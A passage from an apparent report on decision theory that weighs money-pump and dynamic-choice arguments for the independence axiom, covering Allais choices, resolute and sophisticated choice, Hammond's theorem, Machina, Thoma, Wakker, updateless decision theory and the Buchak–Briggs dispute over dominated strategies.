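Only people who prefer G to $1M will pay the fee to keep $1M, and someone who chooses L1 and L4 can instead prefer $1M to G. The weighted-utility agent described earlier, which gives the outcome $0 eleven times the weight of a prize, scores G at 0.952 and $1M at 1. If we threaten to offer it G for its $1M, it will refuse to pay because it knows it would decline the offer. But if it holds L4 and expects us to offer $1M for G on tickets 1 to 11, it knows it would accept and end up with L3, which it scores at 0.011, compared with 0.02 for L4. It will therefore pay a small fee to keep L4.

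If an agent is indifferent between G and $1M, Gustafsson points out, the Allais choices do not violate even the standard form of the axiom, which applies only when the agent strictly prefers one of the two. The choices still violate a condition much like branch independence, under which changing a shared outcome must not reverse a preference. The Constant-Outcomes Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* targets violations of this condition, so it works however the agent ranks G against $1M.

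Suppose the agent owns a ticket that gives it L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, it can pay two pennies to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. It prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, so it will pay whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, it can pay one penny to cancel these offers and keep its ticket.

If the agent refuses to cancel, it will effectively hold a coin toss between L4 and L1, minus two pennies. That toss gives a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, as does a coin toss between L3 and L2. The agent is therefore choosing between losing one penny and losing two, with the same chances of each prize either way, and it pays the one penny. It could have kept its original ticket for free by refusing every offer.

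This money pump also assumes that the agent prefers one prospect to another if each outcome of the first is better than an equally likely outcome of the second. Disliking risk is no reason to reject this assumption, and Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger dominance principle. A defender of the Allais choices therefore has to object to how the agent in this pump moves through the decision tree rather than to how it compares the two tickets.

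### Two pennies without foresight

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised an older pump that takes the agent's money in two steps. In a version adapted to the example agent, the agent starts with L2, which pays $1M on tickets 12 to 100 and gives G on tickets 1 to 11. Before the draw, it pays a penny to have G replaced by $1M, because it prefers L1 to L2. If one of tickets 1 to 11 then comes up, it pays a second penny to get G back. It ends up with what it would have had anyway, minus one penny if the ticket is one of 12 to 100, and two pennies otherwise.

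*Money pumping* (Armstrong 2009) turns this example into a theorem. It defines a strong money pump as a series of trades that returns both parties to where they started before any lottery has been settled. The exploiter can repeat the trades until the agent has no money left. In a weak money pump, a lottery may be settled during the trades, and the agent ends up with what it would have had without trading, so the exploiter can profit only once from each lottery. In both, the agent accepts every trade because it either prefers the trade or is indifferent, and it strictly prefers at least one.

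Armstrong proves that an agent with complete, continuous preferences is immune to strong money pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. Such an agent with transitive preferences is immune to weak money pumps if and only if its preferences also satisfy independence. For the second result, he restates independence as the principle that if one mixture is better than another, it must be better on at least one branch. An agent that violates this principle will sign a contract to exchange the mixture it holds for one that it prefers but that is no better on either branch. After the draw, it will agree to trade back. An agent that satisfies the principle can't be money-pumped this way, because on at least one branch it now has something strictly better, which it won't return for nothing.

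The example agent has transitive preferences, so nobody can use a strong money pump against it. Foresight also protects it against the weak one. If the agent knows that it would later pay to get G back, it can see that paying the first penny would gain it nothing, so it does not pay. Armstrong acknowledges that an agent that looks ahead can behave as if it satisfied independence in such cases. If the agent does not know about the second offer, it loses only because the exploiter knows more than it does, and *Money-Pump Arguments* does not count such a loss as a sign of irrationality.

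The two pumps therefore exploit different agents. The naive agent pays no fee in the first pump, but it loses money to the two-penny pump even when it knows about both offers, because it plans to stick with $1M and then doesn't. The sophisticated agent pays the fee, which removes the later choice, but refuses the two-penny pump because it would be paying for a promise it knows it would break. The resolute agent pays the first penny of the two-penny pump and then keeps to L1, so it has bought something it wanted and has no reason to complain.

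### An argument with no exploiter

Gustafsson also gives an argument without payments or predictions. It needs only a short decision tree in which the agent chooses between A and B if an event with probability p occurs, and gets C otherwise. The main premise, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Prospect Guidance, is that a rational agent doesn't follow a plan at any node it might reach if it prefers the prospect of another plan available at that node.

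Without the fee in its tree, the example agent can only plan to swap or plan to keep its $1M. It prefers the plan to keep before the draw, but prefers to swap if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. Whatever it does, it therefore acts against its own preference at some point, violating the principle before the draw if it would swap and afterwards if it would keep the $1M. On the assumption that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality, the agent's preferences are irrational.

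This argument has only two premises, but the Principle of Prospect Guidance demands a lot. Applied before the draw, it requires the agent to carry out its best plan, and applied afterwards, it requires the agent to consider only what it can still get. A resolute agent rejects the second requirement, so it does not accept that keeping its $1M is against its own interests.

Gustafsson also has to restrict the principle, because some decision trees with infinitely many alternatives would force even expected utility maximisers to violate it. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. The agent may stop at any point, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all its gains and pay a further sum. Whatever the agent does, it ends up with less than it could have had, so such an outcome is not always a sign of irrationality. The book therefore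 relies on the narrower charge that the agent pays an exploiter for something it could have kept for free.

### Hammond's theorem

The pumps and the dominance argument rely on the same conflict between plans and later choices. Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) showed that an agent can avoid this conflict in every decision tree only if it satisfies independence. Gul and Lantto's *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (1990) gives a short version of the argument that compares two trees. In the terms used here, suppose the agent ranks all prospects and prefers A to B.

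1. If the agent simply has to choose between A and B, it chooses A.
2. Now suppose that an event with probability p leads to the same choice, and that the agent otherwise gets C. If the event occurs, the agent can still reach only A and B. By separability, it must choose as it would if the choice stood alone, so it chooses A.
3. By dynamic consistency, what it does at this point must agree with the plan that was best at the start. The plan to take A was therefore better than the plan to take B.
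4. The plan to take A gives the agent A with probability p and C otherwise. If the agent reduces sequences of choices and draws to their overall probabilities, it values the plan exactly as it values the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, and likewise for B.
5. It therefore prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.

The argument holds for any prospects A, B and C and any value of p, so the agent satisfies independence. If its preferences are also continuous, it maximises expected utility.

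Hammond starts with a rule that identifies the acceptable options at each choice node of every finite tree, without assuming that the agent has a ranking. At each node, the rule must treat the rest of the tree as a separate problem. It must also lead to the same results in any two trees that make the same results available. From these conditions he derives a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies independence. He calls the requirement that only the available results matter "consequentialism", while many later economists use that word for separability alone.

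In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) presents a summary of the paper that an AI model drafted and Hammond approved. According to the summary, the rule must always declare at least one option acceptable. Completeness comes almost entirely from this requirement, because an agent that picks arbitrarily between options it can't compare behaves just like one that finds them equally good. In a comment on the post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem concerns how we can represent an agent's behaviour, not how the agent should deliberate. This objection could help an agent whose choices fit expected utility even though its reasoning doesn't, but it doesn't help the example agent, whose choices don't fit expected utility.

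### Three ways out

Since the proof is valid, an agent that violates independence must give up dynamic consistency, separability or the reduction of sequential choices.

If the example agent gives up dynamic consistency, it plans to keep its $1M and then takes G. An agent that foresees this change of plan will pay the fee, so giving up dynamic consistency does not protect it from the pump. If the example agent instead gives up separability, it can keep its $1M on tickets 1 to 11 because of what could have happened on the other tickets. Machina defends this second option.

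An agent can also give up only part of separability. Gul and Lantto propose that if an agent's best prospect is still available at a later node, and everything else available there was also available at the start, the agent should still be willing to choose that prospect, since nothing has happened that could disappoint or elate it. They also consider a condition on combining equally good plans. If the best plans for getting to work are to drive in rain and cycle in sunshine, or to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine, then it should be just as good to drive in rain and walk in sunshine.

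Gul and Lantto prove that each of these conditions is equivalent to betweenness for agents that carry out their best plans, reduce compound lotteries and have continuous preferences that respect stochastic dominance. Betweenness rules out the example agent but not the weighted-utility agent. It also rules out the mother who wants to toss a coin, but they suggest that her preference has more to do with fairness than with rational choice under uncertainty. Satisfying betweenness doesn't protect the weighted-utility agent from money pumps, though. We have seen that it pays to keep L4, and it can avoid paying only by violating separability in that tree.

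The remaining option is to give up reduction. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, cite Uzi Segal's 1990 theory as one that keeps both dynamic consistency and separability. An agent can do this by folding back the tree, which means replacing each later gamble with a sure outcome it considers equally good, then scoring the earlier stage as if it led to these outcomes.

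For the example agent, G is as good as a sure outcome with a utility of 1.653. Planning to swap therefore gives it an 11% chance of 1.653 and an 89% chance of 1, which it scores at 1 + 0.11² × 0.653 = 1.008. This is better than keeping $1M for certain, so the agent plans to swap, refuses to pay the fee, and swaps if it gets the chance. But if L2 is settled in a single draw, the agent still scores it at 0.9901 and prefers L1. It can therefore make the Allais choices without being exploited by the pump.

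Folding back also protects it from the pump on L2 and L3. It scores a coin toss between L4 and L1 at 0.265 and one between L3 and L2 at 0.257, so it is willing to wait for the offers if they cost little enough. The two tosses have the same overall probabilities, but the agent no longer considers them equally good.

The drawback of this solution is that the agent cares about how it learns its result. The table shows the agent's scores for a 37.5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 12.5% chance of nothing.

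| How the agent learns the result | Score |
|---|---|
| All at once | 0.906 |
| From a coin toss, where tails pays $1M and heads leads to a 75% chance of $5M | 1.031 |
| By hearing first whether it has won $5M and, if not, whether it gets $1M or nothing | 0.831 |

The agent would give up 0.2 in utility, a fifth of the value of $1M, to learn the result from the coin instead of hearing about the $5M first. A love of suspense might justify this. But if the agent cares only about money, it is paying to reorder announcements that don't affect its chances of getting money.

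Anyone who regards the rank-dependent rule as a norm faces another difficulty. Sarin and Wakker require an agent that follows such a rule at each stage to rank whole plans by a rule of the same kind. They prove that a rank-dependent agent can do this only if it departs from expected utility in at most one stage, and the same limit applies to betweenness. So if the example agent uses r(p) = p² at both stages, its ranking of whole plans breaks the axioms that were supposed to justify the rule.

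Hill (2020) rejects the choice between these options. He argues that, when probabilities are unknown, economists have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better version removes the conflict. People's behaviour nevertheless differs along these lines. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose both before and after receiving a signal about a draw from an urn. Most of those who disliked unknown probabilities violated dynamic consistency, separability or both, and they were more likely to satisfy separability than dynamic consistency. This suggests that many people judge later choices by what is still ahead of them, which leaves open whether they should.

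### Does it matter if nobody is trying to exploit the agent?

The pump isn't very alarming in practice. The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and convince it that the offer will come. If the agent refuses the fee of perhaps $9,900, the exploiter must also be ready to hand over G for $1M on tickets 1 to 11. That would cost the exploiter $390,000 on average, counting the tickets on which no swap takes place. An agent that suspects a bluff can safely refuse. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong remarks that someone who is nervous about uncertainty may see such a trade as a service, and feel exploited only afterwards.

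*Money-Pump Arguments* bases its argument on the invulnerability assumption, which is motivated by the idea that whether an agent is rational can't be a matter of luck. It does not claim that pumps are likely or that violating the axioms has bad effects. An exploiter only makes a fault in the preferences easy to see. The same choice could arise without an exploiter, for example if the agent owned an asset that it might later be able to exchange for a risky one, and could pay a small sum to give up the right to exchange it.

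One can doubt this assumption because a disposition, like a good rule of thumb, may be sensible in the circumstances an agent actually faces and still fail in strange ones. But this doubt supports a defence of useful habits better than one of ideal rationality. Buchak claims that violating independence is rationally permissible, which is a stronger claim than that it rarely does harm, so the rarity of exploiters does not help her.

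A better reply is that the agent makes no mistake when it pays. To keep the whole $1M, it would have to refuse the swap later, and it can't now make its later self do that. Given what it expects, paying the fee is its best option. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying may be rational given the agent's preferences, but replies that the argument targets the preferences themselves. Nothing outside the agent stops it from refusing to pay the fee and then refusing the swap. It pays only because it knows it will want G if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up.

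This reveals a conflict, but describing it requires an assumption about how the agent will choose on those tickets. An agent that takes into account the risks it has already run can refuse the swap without going against its considered preference, and it has no reason to pay. The pump is therefore evidence against combining violations of independence with judging each choice only by what lies ahead, but it doesn't show which of the two to give up.

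## Can an agent escape exploitation by sticking to its plan?

The example agent pays the fee because it expects to swap its $1M for G, the 10/11 chance of $5M, if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. If it could rely on itself to refuse the swap, it could refuse to pay the fee and keep the whole $1M. Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen have both argued that a rational agent can do this, and both reject separability. In 1989, Machina argued that a risk the agent has already run still affects how its remaining options compare. In his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen defended carrying out the plan one judged best at the start.

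### Two ways to keep the million

McClennen called his approach resolute choice. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito explains that a resolute agent chooses a plan by its evaluation at the start of the tree and follows it, even when the plan later calls for an option it likes less. If the fee lowers its utility by 0.005, a resolute version of the example agent refuses to pay and then keeps its $1M on tickets 1 to 11, although at that point it would rather have G (1.653 against 1).

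Carrying out its best plan protects the agent from every money pump. The agent can always refuse every offer, which leaves it with what it would have had after paying, plus the money. Any rule that respects stochastic dominance ranks this plan above the plan to pay, so an agent that uses such a rule and carries out its best plan never pays.

Machina's agent reaches the same result without overruling a preference. When it compares its remaining options, it scores the whole original lottery, including the parts that did not happen. On tickets 1 to 11, the example agent compares an 11% chance of $1M with an 11% chance of G, each combined with the 89% chance of $1M that did not come up. These combinations are L1 and L2, which it scores at 1 and 0.9901, so it prefers to keep its $1M. Machina holds that a past risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but is still relevant.

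Lotito regards the two approaches as largely equivalent, though formalised differently, and in this tree they lead to the same choices. But they explain those choices differently, and in other problems they can lead to different ones. Lotito describes a problem of Hammond's in which someone wants to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop, but will want to continue once addicted. A resolute agent starts, and later stops because it planned to. Machina's argument doesn't apply, because the problem involves no chance, so there is no past risk to take into account. Suppose instead that the example agent hears about the swap only after one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up. A resolute agent has no plan for the swap, so it takes G. An agent with Machina's preferences still counts the other 89 tickets, on which it would have had $1M, and keeps what it has.

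### Remembering risks that came to nothing

On Machina's view, two agents with the same scoring rule, money and offer may rationally choose differently because of what might have happened to them. If tickets 12 to 100 had paid nothing instead of $1M, the example agent would now be comparing L3 (0.0121) with L4 (0.02), so would take G.

The size of the past risk matters too. Suppose the agent is guaranteed $1M but, with some probability, will be offered a chance of $5M in exchange. The table shows how likely the $5M must be for the agent to accept.

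| Probability that the offer would come | Lowest chance of $5M the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 100% (a fresh choice) | 70.7% |
| 50% | 82.3% |
| 11% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 99.5% |

An agent that initially gave the offer a 1% chance of coming will therefore turn down a 99% chance of $5M when it comes. When the agent evaluates plans at the start, a small probability q of ending up with nothing lowers a plan's score by about 2q, while a small probability s of $5M raises it by only s². The less likely the offer was, the less the $5M counts relative to the risk of ending up with nothing.

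Border and Segal published a general result of this kind in 1994, which Wakker discusses in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (1997). If the score varies smoothly with the probabilities, and what would have happened otherwise stays fixed, preferences that count past risks approach those of an expected utility maximiser as the present situation becomes less probable. In the table, they approach those of a maximiser who considers $5M no better than $1M. This is awkward for Machina's defence, because almost any situation an agent finds itself in was improbable far enough in advance. An agent that counted every past risk might violate independence in its plan for its whole life but hardly ever in a particular decision.

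The agent would also have to remember a great deal, because its current decision depends on everything that might have happened but didn't. Wakker counts this as a drawback of the approach. Machina answers that the agent may ignore events from long ago if their effect on the distant future has faded.

### Six forms of resoluteness

*Money-Pump Arguments* finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. The following descriptions apply each version to the example agent after one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up.

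- The Counter-Preferential Approach: the agent prefers G but keeps its $1M, because that was the plan.
- The Revision Approach: when it adopted the plan, the agent changed its preferences, so it now prefers $1M to G.
- The Constraint Approach: having adopted the plan, the agent is no longer able to take G.
- The Second-Order Approach: the agent still prefers G, but it also has a higher-order preference for being steadfast, and acts on that.
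- The Fine-Grained Approach: the agent cares about whether it keeps to its plan, so it prefers $1M with the plan kept to G with the plan broken.
- The Conservative Approach: the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it.

The Conservative Approach does not help here, because the example agent prefers G. It could help an agent that is indifferent between its options or can't compare them, and it would block the book's money pump for completeness. Gustafsson replies that an agent with no preference for keeping to its plan makes no obvious mistake by departing from it.

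The Constraint Approach conflicts with ordinary experience, since people who have made a plan can usually still break it. If adopting a plan removed the later choice, adopting it would be an extra option at the start, and the agent would face a different tree. The exploiter could then charge enough for this option to make it unattractive. In the example, the agent already pays the fee to remove the later choice, and the question was how to avoid paying for that. The economist Robert Strotz, who studied changing tastes in 1956, thought nobody could carry out such a plan without some device for binding themselves. McClennen and Machina both argue that an agent can do it without one.

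The Second-Order Approach reduces to the Fine-Grained Approach, because the axioms apply to the agent's overall preferences. If the agent cares about being steadfast, its ranking of the options should already reflect that.

### Against its preference, or with a new one?

*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends violations of the axiom by appeal to resolute choice. One commenter summarises Gustafsson's chapter as a dilemma. The resolute agent either acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or has changed its preference, in which case resoluteness does not defend its original preference.

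Suppose the agent sticks to its plan and chooses $1M even though it still prefers G. On Gustafsson's definition, outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so it has no remaining reason to choose $1M. The agent might answer that the plan leaves it with $1M, whereas an agent that expected to swap would have paid the fee. Gustafsson accepts this as a reason for adopting the plan, but not for carrying it out. Once one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, the alternative to $1M is G, rather than $1M minus the fee. Before the draw, keeping to the plan is worth 0.005 more than paying the fee, but at this point it is worth 0.653 less than choosing G.

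Another commenter on the post finds it strange to insist that an agent must avoid money pumps but may ignore separability because, in their view, both failures leave the agent with less than it could have had. The comparison is not quite fair, because an agent that pays the fee has less money whichever ticket wins, whereas one that turns down G may be giving up nothing. It does give up a prospect it prefers, but whether that is a loss depends on how much weight that preference should carry.

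The agent could instead change its preference. Gustafsson remarks that if agents can escape exploitation only by adopting other preferences, their original ones still look irrational. Escaping the pump this way therefore supports the money-pump argument. The change may also lower the agent's utility. If it would do so by 0.007, the agent would do better to pay the fee of 0.005.

This half of the dilemma works against the Revision Approach, but Machina's agent has not revised anything. At every point it prefers L1 to L2, and at every point it would take G if offered a fresh choice between G and $1M. It has never preferred G after already running an 89% chance of keeping $1M. The post's author gives a similar answer for an agent that maximises the growth rate of its wealth. He says its preference concerns its whole course through the tree, so it has nothing to overrule or change. A reader objects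 that any agent that carries out its plans fits this description, including an expected utility maximiser. To illustrate the point, the author would need an agent that would depart from its plan if it looked only at what was still possible. The example agent is such an agent, because on tickets 1 to 11 it would then take G.

Gustafsson therefore argues against such an agent in the same way he argues against the Fine-Grained Approach, which covers anyone who cares how they arrived at their final holding. He argues that merely having made a plan is no reason to follow it. He also argues that it is not rational to care about being money-pumped for its own sake, because by the time the agent chooses, the chance to keep everything for free is a sunk cost.

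He works this out for an agent with cyclic preferences that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and plans to keep A by refusing every trade. When it is finally offered C, this agent wants to trade. It already preferred C to A when it made the plan, so the plan's only advantage was that it avoided a payment. The example agent is in a better position. Before the draw, it prefers keeping its $1M on tickets 1 to 11 to taking G there, because keeping it guarantees the million. It can therefore say that it cares about that guarantee, not about following the plan or avoiding the pump.

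Gustafsson would answer that the guarantee no longer matters once the ticket has been drawn. This is hard to resist if the agent cares only about money, since nothing that could have happened on ticket 50 will make it richer or poorer now. The mother who tosses a coin for her children can resist it more easily, because she may think that the child who lost has had something of value. But *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that ruling out such concerns restricts what an agent may rationally care about, and that purely formal decision theory imposes no such restriction. The pump therefore can't refute Machina's agent without a further premise that rules them out, and that premise is close to the separability that Machina rejects.

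### What is a preference between gambles for?

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma argues that the case against agents who violate independence fails on either of two views about what determines an agent's ends. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, so a critic who calls the agent irrational has to say which of its attitudes determine its ends. These might be its attitudes to prospects, in which case it can want a secure prospect for its own sake. Or they might be only its attitudes to outcomes, in which case it values prospects merely as ways of getting outcomes.

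Suppose first that the agent's attitudes to prospects help determine its ends. If only the prospects still open matter, the example agent is right to take G on tickets 1 to 11, and its earlier preference for L1 is irrelevant. If only the prospects it had at the start matter, it is right to keep its $1M, and its preference for G is irrelevant. Hammond's argument requires the agent to act on both preferences, but each view of which prospects matter supports acting on only one. If both preferences count, the agent has conflicting ends and should look for a compromise, but it need not change its preferences to remove the conflict.

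On this view, we can't even criticise the agent for paying the fee. Someone who wants security for its own sake might prefer a certain outcome to a gamble that would turn out better in every state. If such a desire helps to set the agent's ends, we can't criticise it as instrumentally irrational, and so we have no general instrumental objection to a choice that leaves the agent worse off whatever happens.

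If only outcomes matter, the agent that pays the fee has made a mistake, because it has less money on every ticket than if it had refused both offers. But then it also need not follow its preference between G and $1M. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies it eats and can have either 40 cookies or a coin toss for 100. Neither choice clearly serves its desire for cookies better, so instrumental rationality allows both. In the same way, an agent that wants money may take G or keep the $1M, even if it prefers G. It could also refuse the fee against its preference and then take G, since that gives it L2, which leaves it better off than paying the fee would on 99 tickets out of 100.

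Thoma's own example is Frieda, an agent who makes the Allais choices but prefers $1M to G. Frieda would pay to bind herself to L4 because she expects to choose $1M if the chance comes, though she can avoid paying by choosing G against her preference. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had defended such agents differently, arguing that the plan without the payment isn't really available to an agent that will predictably depart from it. Thoma replies that the plan is unavailable only because the agent always follows its preference over the prospects still open, and that this policy needs a defence, which it lacks if only outcomes matter.

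According to Thoma, Buchak is committed to the outcomes-only view because she holds that one prospect can be rationally preferable to another only if it is better in some state. Anyone who follows Buchak in defending the example agent must therefore accept that paying the fee is a mistake and allow the agent to act against its preferences to avoid paying.

A critic can object that even a preference about means is a considered judgement. If I have considered two ways of pursuing my ends and settled on one, it seems incoherent to take the other, even if I could reasonably have chosen it originally. But the Cookie Monster's preference is a decision about how to pursue cookies, not a belief that one option will bring it more of them. When two such decisions conflict, as the example agent's do before and after the draw, the agent must depart from one of them. The objection shows at most that the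 agent needs some reason to favour the earlier decision, and avoiding a certain loss is a good reason.

Thoma does not permit extreme attitudes to risk, though. She suggests that it may be irrational to give up 99 cookies for a coin toss that might win 100. If the offer was unlikely enough, the example agent's plan may require it to turn down a 99% chance of $5M to keep $1M. An agent that wants only money could find it hard to defend that choice as one of several reasonable ways to get money.

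### Choices the agent never had to make

In the cases so far, the agent had no decision to make on the branch that didn't occur. In most real decision trees it would have had one, and Wakker shows that this makes it harder to say what a resolute agent prefers. The following case keeps the structure of his example but uses this report's agent. A coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, the agent can choose an 80% chance of $5M, a 70% chance of $5M or a certain $1M. If it lands tails, only the last two options are available. The table gives the agent's score for each plan.

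| Choice on heads | 70% chance of $5M on tails | $1M on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $5M | 1.125 | 0.97 |
| 70% chance of $5M | 0.98 | 0.845 |
| $1M | 0.845 | 1 |

The best plan is to take the 80% chance on heads and the 70% chance on tails. Suppose the coin lands heads, and we ask how the agent ranks the two options it didn't plan to take. One method, which Wakker calls committed updating and describes as routine among economists, assumes that the agent would have followed its plan on tails. The agent then ranks the 70% chance of $5M above $1M, with values of 0.98 and 0.845.

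But if the 80% chance had never been on offer, the best plan would have been to take $1M on both sides of the coin, so a resolute agent would have taken $1M on heads. Committed updating thus makes the ranking of two options depend on a third option that is better than both. Wakker proposes strategic updating instead, which scores each option together with the best choice on tails to go with it. The $1M then scores 1, because the agent could also have taken $1M on tails, and the 70% chance still scores 0.98. Wakker proves that this method always agrees with a resolute agent's choice.

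The problem is that the value of $1M on heads now depends on a choice the agent will never have to make. In a more extreme case from Wakker, an agent prefers an even mixture of two prizes to either prize alone. On heads, it can take the first prize outright and count it as half of a mixture, because it would have taken the second on tails. Whichever prize it took on heads, it could say it would have taken the other on tails. Wakker grants that readers may dismiss such claims as "vacuous promises". He attributes their discomfort to an attachment to separability, and adds that one can also read his result as a criticism of resolute choice.

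In more complicated trees, an agent that counts past risks can't decide what to do on one branch until it has decided what it would have done on all the others. This problem doesn't arise in the tree with the fee, because the agent has no choice to make on tickets 12 to 100. An expected utility maximiser never has the problem, because its score for a plan is a sum with a separate term for each branch. If a coin flip determines the branch, it can choose the best option on heads without thinking about tails.

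### Updateless agents

Updateless decision theory developed from similar ideas on LessWrong. An updateless agent compares policies, each of which prescribes an action for every observation it might make. Whatever it observes, it follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In the tree with the fee, an updateless version of the example agent keeps its $1M on tickets 1 to 11. It needn't have made a plan in advance, because it can work out on the spot which policy would have been best. Since it chooses what to do on heads and on tails together, it follows Wakker's strategic method.

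Wei Dai, who wrote up the theory in 2009, recalls in a comment on the post that the theory came partly from doubts about independence. Two months before the write-up, he had argued that the axiom fails for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about one's own place in the world. For example, an agent that has been copied may not know which of the two copies it is. Both copies exist, so what one gets can complement what the other gets. Samuelson's argument that prizes on different branches never occur together therefore doesn't apply here. Another LessWrong writer, Vladimir Nesov, then pointed out that the problem extends to more general kinds of uncertainty.

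Garrabrant drew a stronger conclusion in a 2022 comment that the post quotes. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. An updateless agent keeps caring about them. He therefore thinks the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to see that "all of utility theory is wrong".

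His description fits Hammond's theorem and the money pumps, since both assume separability. But an updateless agent need not violate independence. Each policy leads to a lottery over final outcomes, and an agent can rank these lotteries by expected utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the policy of swapping on tickets 1 to 11 scores 1.09 and the policy of keeping the $1M scores 1. An updateless expected utility maximiser therefore swaps. It would also swap if it updated, because the other tickets add 0.89 to both scores.

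An updateless agent can even violate separability while obeying the axiom. Suppose an accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that considers only the outcomes it can still reach will refuse to pay on tails, because paying gains it nothing. But for an agent that values money linearly, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An expected utility maximiser that chooses between policies therefore pays. Its choice on tails depends on what would have happened on heads, but its ranking of lotteries is still linear in the probabilities.

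Updatelessness thus defeats some of the best-known arguments for independence, but it isn't itself an argument against the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* treats updateless decision theory as evidence that the most coherent agents may violate independence, but Wei Dai's own version of the theory used expected utility.

The post also discusses an argument for independence that applies to whole policies. In *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* (2012), Benja Fallenstein imagines a genie, a perfect AI that acts on someone's behalf by choosing among all possible lookup tables, each of which specifies an action for every conceivable situation. She compares independence to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a course of action look more attractive, and the other would make it look no less attractive, then it should already look more attractive before the experiment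 is run.

The post's author accepts this argument for the genie, which sees all possible histories from outside time, but not for an agent that makes its decisions one after another. This is an odd reply for a supporter of updatelessness, because an updateless agent chooses among complete policies just as the genie does. A better reply would be that Fallenstein's rule, like Ahmed's event-wise dominance principle, relies on how attractive the options look after each result. An updateless agent doesn't choose on that basis, so it needs a further reason to let those evaluations decide how it ranks its policies beforehand.

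Wei Dai does not claim to have settled the question either. In his write-up, he used expected utility to handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and called this a "temporary placeholder". As far as he knows, nobody has found what should replace it.

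## Is it irrational to pay a foreseen price or to refuse free information?

Unlike a resolute agent, an agent that accepts separability can't keep its $1M on tickets 1 to 11. If it foresees that it will take G, it pays the fee before the draw, and its defenders think it is right to pay.

Defenders of paying treat the agent's later choice as a fact it has to plan around. The agent would rather refuse the fee and then keep its $1M, but it can't commit to that before the draw. It can only refuse now and decide about the swap when the time comes. On this view, paying is the best option it has, because the fee buys control over its later choice.

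People often pay such prices. For example, someone who expects to squander their savings may accept a lower interest rate on an account that penalises early withdrawals. They usually do so because they expect temptation to change what they want. The example agent, however, has the same utilities and r before and after the draw, and it changes its mind only because it has learned something.

### A bonus the agent turns down

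In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that Buchak's theory can lead an agent to adopt a dominated strategy, which is a series of acts over time that leads to a worse outcome than some other series in every possible state.

In the example at the centre of the dispute, an agent is about to choose between L1 and L2. Someone first offers to tell it whether the winning ticket is one of 1 to 11, and to add a bonus worth 0.005 in utility to whatever it wins if it listens. If the agent listens and hears that the ticket is one of 1 to 11, it will choose L2, which now amounts to G. If it hears that the ticket is one of the others, both lotteries pay $1M. Listening therefore gives it L2 plus the bonus, which scores 0.9951. Declining the offer and choosing L1 scores 1, so the agent declines. Yet if it had listened and then chosen L1, it would have had $1M plus the bonus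 whichever ticket won.

The agent would even give up any amount of utility less than 0.0099 to avoid being told, because L1 scores 0.0099 more than L2. Briggs's lecture slides, *Risk* (2014), contain decision trees for both kinds of mistake, paying to change one's mind and paying to avoid information.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that choosing a dominated strategy is irrational when the better one is available, and she therefore condemns naive agents. But a baseball fan who has no dollar-off coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price for a ticket, even though buying with the coupon would be better wherever they sat. In her book, Buchak had claimed that both resolute and sophisticated choice protect her agents from the charge of irrationality. A resolute agent listens, collects the bonus and chooses L1. A sophisticated agent lacks this option because it cannot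 choose that whole course of action at any one time.

Briggs challenges only the claim about sophisticated choice. The agent can listen now, and it can choose L1 when the time comes. Briggs argues that this makes the strategy available, even if there is no single time at which it is available.

Buchak replies that the answer depends on what we take an agent to be. On one view, an agent is a series of time-slices, or momentary selves, each with its own preferences and decisions. I can influence my later self as I influence other people, by offering rewards or removing options, but I can't choose for it. This view explains why an agent should predict its later choices and plan around them, and implies that its only options are what it can do now. On the other view, the agent is the person as a whole over time, who can choose an entire strategy. But it is then unclear why they should treat their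 own later acts as settled when deciding what to do. Buchak concludes that the reasons for sophisticated choice are also reasons to deny that the better strategy is available.

One could resist this by separating prediction from ability. A smoker may be sure that he will smoke tonight, and plan around it, while admitting that he could refrain. Buchak can accept this and still deny that refraining tonight is an option the smoker has this morning. The remaining dispute is whether anyone is at fault when a series of choices, each the best available, leaves the agent worse off than necessary.

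### Two people in place of one

To answer this, Buchak replaces the agent with two people. The first decides whether to accept the offer without knowing whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1 to 11. The second does know, and will choose between L1 and L2 if the first accepts. Both rank lotteries as the example agent does. The first predicts that the second would choose L2 if the winning ticket were among tickets 1 to 11, so she declines and takes L1. Both would have preferred to accept the offer and end up with L1 plus the bonus.

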